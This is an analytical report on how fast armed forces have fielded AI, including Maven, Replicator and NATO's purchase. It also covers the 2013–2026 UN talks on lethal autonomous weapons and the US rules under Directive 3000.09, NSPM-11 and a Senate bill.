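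The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding, by the end of September. The 107 months between the project's start and this order overstate how long fielding took. Gregory Allen reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2017 that analysts were using Maven's first algorithms against Islamic State that December, eight months after the project began.

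Spreading Maven across the armed forces took far longer than fielding a first version. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir, initially for five combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or for a function such as transport). A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

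Feinberg's reasons for the new status bear on whether fielding has outrun the rules. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the memo, in which he wrote that the status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. The Pentagon was promising these benefits for a system that its forces had used for years and were then using in a war, though Maven may well have met good standards before.

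A custom-built system takes years to field because it has to be connected to sensors, maps and classified databases, and its users need training. Once the military has a platform like Maven, it can plug in commercial models. These arrive finished, so the remaining work is mostly contracts, security clearance and installation. The long lags of the past decade may therefore be a bad guide to the next one, because much of the time went into building things the Pentagon now has.

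### Replicator and its successors

The military appears slower in fielding drones. On 28 August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, which was to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025 to counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a congressional hearing that October that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) cites a former defence official as saying that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Replicator's former director also spoke of hundreds delivered and "thousands more on contract".

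Few military AI plans are as easy to assess as this one, because officials had announced both a quantity and a date. It is less clear how many of the delivered drones count as autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon kept most details secret. The systems it confirmed included a version of Anduril's potentially autonomous Altius drone.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to a Defense One (2026) commentary. The group received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year. For 2027, the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. This would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

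Most of that jump probably reflects a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request pools "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) gives a more useful baseline of $13.4 billion, the total sought for autonomous systems in 2026. The $53.6 billion sought for 2027 is four times that, though the categories may not match exactly. If Congress approves the request and the money produces working drones, the increase would still be very large and hard to reconcile with the idea that budgets show no race.

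The organisation has changed as quickly as the budget. In April 2026 Hegseth promised Congress a lower-level autonomous warfare command, and US Southern Command was already launching its own (DefenseScoop, 2026). A Senate committee backed a separate command under a four-star general in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). A single manager for all unmanned systems followed in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

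In *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Oliverio (2026) quotes Hegseth's explanation that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set tight deadlines for the command's founders: they were to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, well before the October target for initial capability.

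Congress could disrupt this timetable. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, although according to the memo the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass legislation. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money was to come from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in October. After Replicator, it would be rash to treat any of these deadlines as fielding dates.

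### China and NATO

Outsiders studying China's military use of AI rely heavily on procurement records. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards from Chinese military procurement notices of 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters also reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle in February, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model.

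The vehicle's unveiling does not show that it was in service. If it was, China's lag would be shorter than every American lag in the table. A tender shows only that some part of the military wanted to buy something, and even a contract award does not show that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that a combat unit received it. Procurement records may also omit secret purchases, and a military academy's research order can look much like a purchase for frontline units.

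American records give a rough idea of the possible error. Treating OpenAI's 2025 contract as the date of ChatGPT's adoption would have placed adoption more than a year too early, and counting Replicator's orders as deliveries would have overstated deliveries by thousands of drones. Chinese procurement records are therefore good evidence of demand and of which suppliers the military favours, but weak evidence that China is fielding AI faster than the United States.

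NATO's Communications and Information Agency took only six months after setting out its requirement to buy a finished product, a version of the Maven Smart System. It completed the purchase on 25 March 2025 and expected the alliance's operational headquarters to start using the system within 30 days. NATO had adopted principles for the responsible use of AI more than three years earlier, in October 2021. The purchase covers NATO's own command staff, so it is weak evidence of what members' national armies use.

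### Who is ahead of whom

The public dates suggest that armed forces have trailed civilians in adopting language models, although people sometimes assume they have secret AI far better than anything on sale. Orders from presidents and defence secretaries to catch up with the public also suggest a lag, since leaders do not usually give such orders when they are already ahead. Officials who want money and waivers have a motive to stress the gap, but the launch dates show it independently. Secret programmes could change this picture, and Hegseth's January strategy had a classified annex. However, a large hidden lead in general-purpose models would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's eagerness to buy them from companies.

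Military fielding does not lag civilian release for weapons that select their own targets, because these weapons have no civilian market. The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, was in use decades before ChatGPT was released.

Rules sometimes come before military fielding. Directive 3000.09 preceded Replicator by more than ten years. NSM-25 came 14 months before GenAI.mil and a month before the offer of Claude on a classified cloud. But early rules may not last. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that President Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026. It had been in force for 20 months, and ChatGPT and Grok had not yet joined GenAI.mil. The 2026 orders also set deadlines for faster deployment, so counting documents would overstate how much the rules restrain military AI.

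Decision aids best fit the pattern in which the military fields models well after their civilian release and rules come later still. Maven used image recognition five years after AlexNet, and the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles 26 months after that. Those principles were general ones for all AI, and the more specific policy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision aids. International rules are slower still, since the UN talks began three years before Maven and had not ended by 2026.

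## International negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

In thirteen years of talks, governments have agreed on principles and on a description of autonomous weapons, but not on a treaty. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any text they adopt is good evidence of what the least willing government will accept. Passages deleted during negotiation can be better evidence, because they show what particular governments refused, but neither kind of evidence shows how a government uses its own weapons.

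### From the first mandate to 2023

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons, and the first took place in May 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts to build on those meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, which do not ban any weapon but affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

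The parties to the convention hold a review conference about every five years to decide its direction. At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The United States, Russia and India were among the states that opposed this, and the conference only extended the discussions.

In 2023 the parties told the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the mandate as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty. This kept opponents of a treaty in the talks but postponed the main dispute for three years. The group met for ten days a year. In November 2025 the parties met to schedule its last ten days, skipped the general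 debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

### What the rolling text would require

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between sessions. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if its users want to destroy only objects.

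The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It also prohibits aiming an autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one in an attack if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. States could not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. Most of this follows from existing law. The rule on anticipating effects is the most useful addition, because it applies the old ban on indiscriminate attacks to a machine whose behaviour its operator may not foresee.

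The central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the American preference for judgment to the stricter idea of control. According to the draft, states should ensure it through measures such as these:

- A person within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that they can anticipate and control the effects.
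- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation.
- Its users can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each target. A commander might satisfy the whole list by sending a drone to search an empty stretch of road for missile launchers, limiting it to half an hour and one shot, and keeping the ability to recall it, even though the drone would choose which launcher to hit. Sending the same drone over a town for nine hours with no means of recall would probably breach several items. The phrase therefore regulates the conditions of an attack more than the moment of firing, and "context-appropriate" leaves each government room to decide which measures are needed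 under those conditions.

In the draft, certain uses are "prohibited", but states "should" take the measures for human control. The draft also uses "should" for legal reviews, realistic testing, training and steps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Even if states put this wording into a treaty, a government could argue that neglecting these measures broke no binding rule.

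The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, considered a revised draft of July 2026 a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. But in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for two additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not put civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers, at significant risk of unlawful attack. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

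The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A missile launcher always qualifies, but a civilian bus does not, because it may be a lawful target while carrying troops in the morning and back in civilian use when the weapon finds it that afternoon. Earlier drafts had included a similar limit, and the ICRC wanted it restored so that the text would go beyond existing law.

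### The cuts of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus at a session dated 4 September 2026, which ran into the early hours of the next day. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The final text was weaker than the July draft. Human Rights Watch found that it no longer referred to the design and development of weapons, and that it covered only the law of armed conflict instead of all international law. It also dropped ethical considerations and the July draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which had not been in the December version.

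Human Rights Watch blames certain states, "including Russia and the United States". Two diplomatic sources gave Reuters the same account on the last day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). They said that a majority supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The American position had hardened over the previous six months, and the United States had formally asked at least six governments for support. One diplomat took those requests as a sign that the United States wanted a consensus, although presumably on its own terms.

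The Washington Post later published a fuller account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to the summary in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text during the last 15 hours. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) that the session was closed, with UN cameras off and civil-society observers outside. It also reports that the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

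IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) leads with the removal of a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets, the most striking deletion in the Post's account. These summaries all rely on one newspaper's reporting, so they do not corroborate one another. Human Rights Watch's list confirms most of the cuts but does not mention human review of targets, so the evidence for that deletion is weaker.

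The agreed text still says that human judgement and control are necessary to comply with the law, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. The deleted terms were closer to engineering requirements. A government can always assert that it exercises judgement, but if it has a duty to make a weapon reliable, others can ask about failure rates and test results. This suggests that the United States and Russia accept general principles more readily than standards that others could measure them against.

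Both governments may still care about reliability, since a government may be willing to impose a standard on itself but refuse to make it an obligation to others. Xinhua points out that the Pentagon's 2023 directive, then under revision, contained provisions similar to several of those deleted in Geneva.

The meaning of the wording that remained in the report is also disputed. According to the UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and did not require constant direct human control. Turkey also rejected the report as a basis for a binding instrument.

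### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November, had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report, *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an Irish-led group of 50 states wanted experts to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. The expert group had slightly more days than that in the previous three years combined. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the conference chair proposed two years of negotiations on a legally binding protocol, while the United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding text.

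Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's opening Monday and threw the meeting into disarray, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A senior Western diplomat had told Reuters that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. Because the conference works by consensus, a dispute about who may speak can use up time meant for the treaty.

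Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes in detail how the chair's proposal shrank. By Thursday evening its operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" in stages, and at about two on Saturday morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", though the convention's own full title begins with the words "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone.

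On 21 November the parties adopted a two-year mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left the instrument's legal status undecided, so they may eventually adopt it as a binding protocol, but any party can block that.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from Switzerland's foreign ministry that welcomed the mandate as "a significant step forward". A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had chaired the conference, so the ministry was partly judging its own work. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns for a treaty, called the outcome "an empty agreement". Comparing the mandate with the 2023 wording supports a view between the two. States have progressed from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but after three more years of talks they have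 not settled whether it will be legally binding.

This kind of evidence also has limits. Russia made the last objections on the final night, so the United States never had to reveal whether it would have blocked the two o'clock text by itself.

### Positions and reasons

The main argument against a treaty, made by the United States, Russia and Israel, is that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. The United States developed the case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. It argued that governments could adopt non-binding rules sooner and update them as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it. The United States also argued that no one has established that autonomous weapons are inherently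 indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians compared with weapons that lack it.

The point about updating is serious, but it fits poorly with a request for five more years. The claim about civilians may be true of some weapons, such as a missile that recognises a tank and turns away from a bus. But that is a reason to allow weapons that have passed a reliability test, and American diplomats helped remove the word "reliability", among others.

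Russia did not publicly explain its position before the November conference. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. India has long called a binding instrument premature. In September, India and Turkey backed the American preference for guidelines.

China has said since 2018 that it could support a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. Its working papers describe an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and evolves by itself beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support that ban and keep every autonomous weapon it is likely to build. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, records that China joined Israel,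 Russia and the United States in insisting on the word "lethal" in the description of these weapons, while most states wanted to delete it.

European governments disagree with one another, and some have supported two approaches at once. France, Germany and Italy joined the Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, but Britain did not. By mid-November, according to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, France and Germany were also proposing, with Britain, an instrument whose legal force would be left open. France and Germany may have wanted a treaty but prepared a fallback, similar to the compromise the conference eventually reached.

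States that want a treaty include Brazil, Mexico, Ireland and Pakistan. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 could vote in the CCW as parties to it, already a majority of its 128 parties. By the middle of the Review Conference the number had reached 98, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. The coalition says that 130 governments favour a binding instrument in principle and only about a dozen oppose one. The opponents include several of the states most likely to build these weapons.

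The supporters' main legal argument is that existing law is too general. The ICRC thinks the law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Campaigners also object on moral grounds that a machine should never decide to kill a person. Better engineering could resolve much of the legal concern, but not this moral objection.

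### Votes in the General Assembly

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes give a wider picture of states' opinions. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft resolution first, and the full Assembly (the plenary) votes again weeks later. Austria was the lead sponsor of the resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| Year | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
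|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First Committee, 1 November | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2023 | Plenary, 22 December (resolution 78/241) | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | First Committee, 5 November | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2024 | Plenary, 2 December (resolution 79/62) | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | First Committee, 6 November | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | Plenary, 1 December (resolution 80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, after a change of president. India voted no in 2023, while China and Israel abstained. Israel voted no in 2025.

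These majorities overstate support for a treaty. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York. The third went further and called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements with a view to future negotiations. A government could vote for any of them without committing itself to a prohibition. The number of states that spoke in favor of a binding instrument in November 2026, 98, is a better measure of support, though it still counts only statements.

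### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also made non-binding commitments. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. Endorsing states pledge to test their military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not provide for inspections or penalties. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

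The other voluntary effort is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a short call to action. About as many supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a text setting out 20 principles, according to Reuters. They included Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

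This record weakens the American case for guidelines. Voluntary texts lost support as they matured, and the United States itself stayed out of the latest one. If the legal form of a treaty were the only obstacle, these texts should have kept or gained support. But voluntary texts can be fast when a leading power wants them. The United States revised its own declaration only nine months after the first version.

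### Whether any text reaches decision aids

The CCW texts address weapons that act alone. The September 2026 report describes a system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Decision aids fall outside that description because a person still approves the strike, however quickly. The rolling text's provision on automation bias would not cover them either, because it concerns users of autonomous weapons.

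Earlier drafts of the report required the parts of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted version refers to weapons and components "operating together". Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, that this is a looser test. In a military network, one sensor may spot a candidate target, an analytical program may check it and any of several weapons may fire. Since the report's description depends on what a system is capable of doing, a sensor or program might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it could supply data to one. States might then have to include it in a weapons review under Article 36.

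The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. If Sari is right, the text would cover some decision aids merely because they are connected to a weapon that fires without approval, but it would not address hasty human approval.

The summaries of the Post's report do not make clear what the reportedly deleted requirement for human review would have involved. If a person had to review each target just before the strike, the weapon would arguably no longer be acting without human intervention, and the rule would have come close to a ban on autonomous attacks. If the review could take place hours earlier, or cover a whole class of targets, the requirement would have been much milder.

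The voluntary texts cover decision aids. The Political Declaration applies to military AI generally, which the State Department has said includes decision-support systems, and the REAIM documents are similarly broad. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions in the plenary, and asked for views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. None of these instruments creates legal duties, and the process that might create them mostly excludes targeting software.

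### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. States have done this before with anti-personnel landmines. When CCW talks failed to ban them in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined.

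Even so, the treaty's parties destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines almost stopped. The Landmine Monitor, a research project that tracks the treaty, recorded more than 9,000 casualties of mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Clearance, aid and the end of some conflicts also contributed to this fall, and new wars later pushed the number up again.

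Some of this could carry over to autonomous weapons. A treaty among the 98 supporters could stop them from buying such weapons or letting their companies export the parts. It could also require them to refuse to assist allies who use the weapons. If France, Germany and Italy joined, the United States would have to consider their obligations when it planned operations with them. A clear rule might at least make an attack that went wrong more politically damaging for governments outside the treaty.

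But landmines were easier to ban than autonomous weapons. Inspectors can count and destroy mines, whereas a drone's autonomy may lie only in its software. Mines were also old and cheap, and many armies could give them up without losing much. Autonomous weapons are a new technology, and the states most likely to stay out of a ban are leading their development. A ban could therefore bind mainly countries that were unlikely to field them.

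Military pressure has also weakened the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. The security dilemma would lead one to expect this from states that fear a neighbour outside the agreement. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty from the start, and Ukraine would have little reason to join a treaty that did not bind Russia, which is attacking it.

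One success of the CCW supports keeping the major powers in the negotiations. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the ban. It covered a narrow class of weapons with limited military value. A similarly narrow rule, perhaps against autonomous weapons that target people, might be easier to agree on than a general treaty. But the ICRC asked for that rule in August 2026, and the expert group left it out of its report.

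## United States rules and the rules of other states

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force, so national rules matter most. The American rules are unusually public but easy to change, because Directive 3000.09 is an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite, and five days later a Senate committee finished a bill that would put much of the existing policy into law.

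### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

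| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the weapon, its controls and the training confirm this |
| Time and area | The weapon will stop or ask its operator if it cannot keep to the intended limits | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of risks to them | No separate item |
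| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy interference | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
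| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For a major programme, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. Earlier research needs no approval. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, said the directive did not cover science and technology work. The Pentagon requires both reviews only for weapons it develops and then fields, so a drone it bought ready-made would presumably face only the second review.

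The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. That is reasonable, since any weapon that fires carries some risk, but reviewers must decide what is acceptable. The second review does cover civilians indirectly, because tests must reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, a term defined to include unacceptable collateral damage.

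An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Suppose the Pentagon approved a drone to hunt missile launchers in open desert, and a contractor later retrained it to find them in towns. The new environment would probably require a new review, but a small monthly software update might not, even if a series of them eventually changed the drone's behaviour as much. The directive partly covers these gradual changes by requiring separate tests of software changes.

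### Exemptions and waivers

Some weapons do not need the senior review, although they still need a legal review and must meet the directive's testing requirements:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks.
- Operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft.
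- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only if the weapon's targets are objects. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is exempt while an operator supervises it. If the navy wanted the gun to select swimmers or sailors by itself, it would need senior approval. The directive does not cover some weapons, including cyber weapons and mines, or systems that are not weapons.

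In cases of "urgent military need", the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver would not formally remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. Congress's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defense secretary to notify legislators of waivers, but they cannot veto them.

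### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

The phrase implies some practical requirements. Designers must build controls that trained operators readily understand, that show the system's status, and that provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

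Under the directive, a commander would need to understand what an autonomous drone would treat as a target and where it might go wrong. But as under the Geneva draft, nobody would have to look at the particular target before the drone hit it. The directive also doesn't require a continuous radio link or a minimum time for thinking about an attack. It contains no test for when judgment has fallen below the appropriate level, so two commanders could apply that standard quite differently.

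### What changed between 2012 and 2023

According to the Pentagon's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the core of the directive did not change in 2023. The directive still aims to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures", a phrase the Federation of American Scientists quoted from the 2012 version. Horowitz described the revisions as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said the department released them when it did because it has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. His explanation counts against reading the revision as a response to rapid technical progress.

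The new version did add material on AI. It required weapons to follow the ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and it gave the chief digital and AI office a role in monitoring and testing guidance. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported on a new working group to support the senior reviews. Programme managers can also ask this group whether their weapon needs a review.

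The 2012 directive exempted supervised defences of crewed bases and vehicles from senior approval. In one of its less noticed changes, the 2023 version extended the exemption to networked defences and to weapons protecting uncrewed craft. As armed forces deploy more drones, they will have more craft that they can defend with weapons that do not need this approval.

### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

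Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, or NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. The White House text has four "pillars":

- *Adoption* directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available.
- *Adaptation* favours commercial and open-source AI that agencies can adjust to their needs.
- *Assurance* requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing, and that no supplier can disable.
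- *Accountability* prohibits censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and keeps commanders responsible for meeting these obligations.

The accountability pillar protects the rights of Americans but contains no similar commitment to civilians in war zones. The memorandum's introduction does mention precise operations that minimise harm to civilians.

The memorandum also requires standard methods for testing and validating national security AI. It gave the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit the methods to two White House officials for review. After review, the methods are to be published "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see them. The instruction mentions high-security systems but not targeting, so a method could satisfy it without measuring how often a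 commander accepts a bad recommendation.

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's 2024 *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) "and associated guidance". A framework published alongside Biden's memorandum had banned certain uses of AI, including removing a human from decisions critical to nuclear launch, and had required risk assessments and other minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. Trump told officials to write a replacement governance policy and a classified annex, both within 90 days.

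Reactions to the memorandum differed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) was more critical and dismissed the memorandum's promises about civil liberties as "lip service". In a statement by Rocco (*White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*), another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the memorandum, including its order to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum's text best supports the Small Wars Journal reading, because it puts speed first but keeps a general requirement for testing. The strength of that requirement depends on the policies that replace the old ones.

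The Pentagon had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must now review it every year. The annual review is close to what Marchant recommended for keeping rules up to date, but it also gives officials a yearly chance to loosen the policy. Trump told officials to account for rapidly changing AI and to respect the chain of command, but did not specify whether the senior review should become stricter, faster or narrower. Analysts have proposed different definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that targeting software should count as part of a weapon.

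No updated directive appears to be public as of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. Vincent's 2 December report on the new autonomous warfare command does not mention one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it, though it did make the 2023 directive public. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some legislators should know whether it has changed. Unless a new version exists, the 2023 text remains in force.

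### The Senate's proposed law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill on 10 June. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the text closely followed a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would put the directive's review process into law, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish the process by signing a new policy. Autonomous weapons and military AI covered by the bill would have to meet further requirements:

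- Human operators can supervise the system.
- They can intervene or terminate its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms let a person take manual control.
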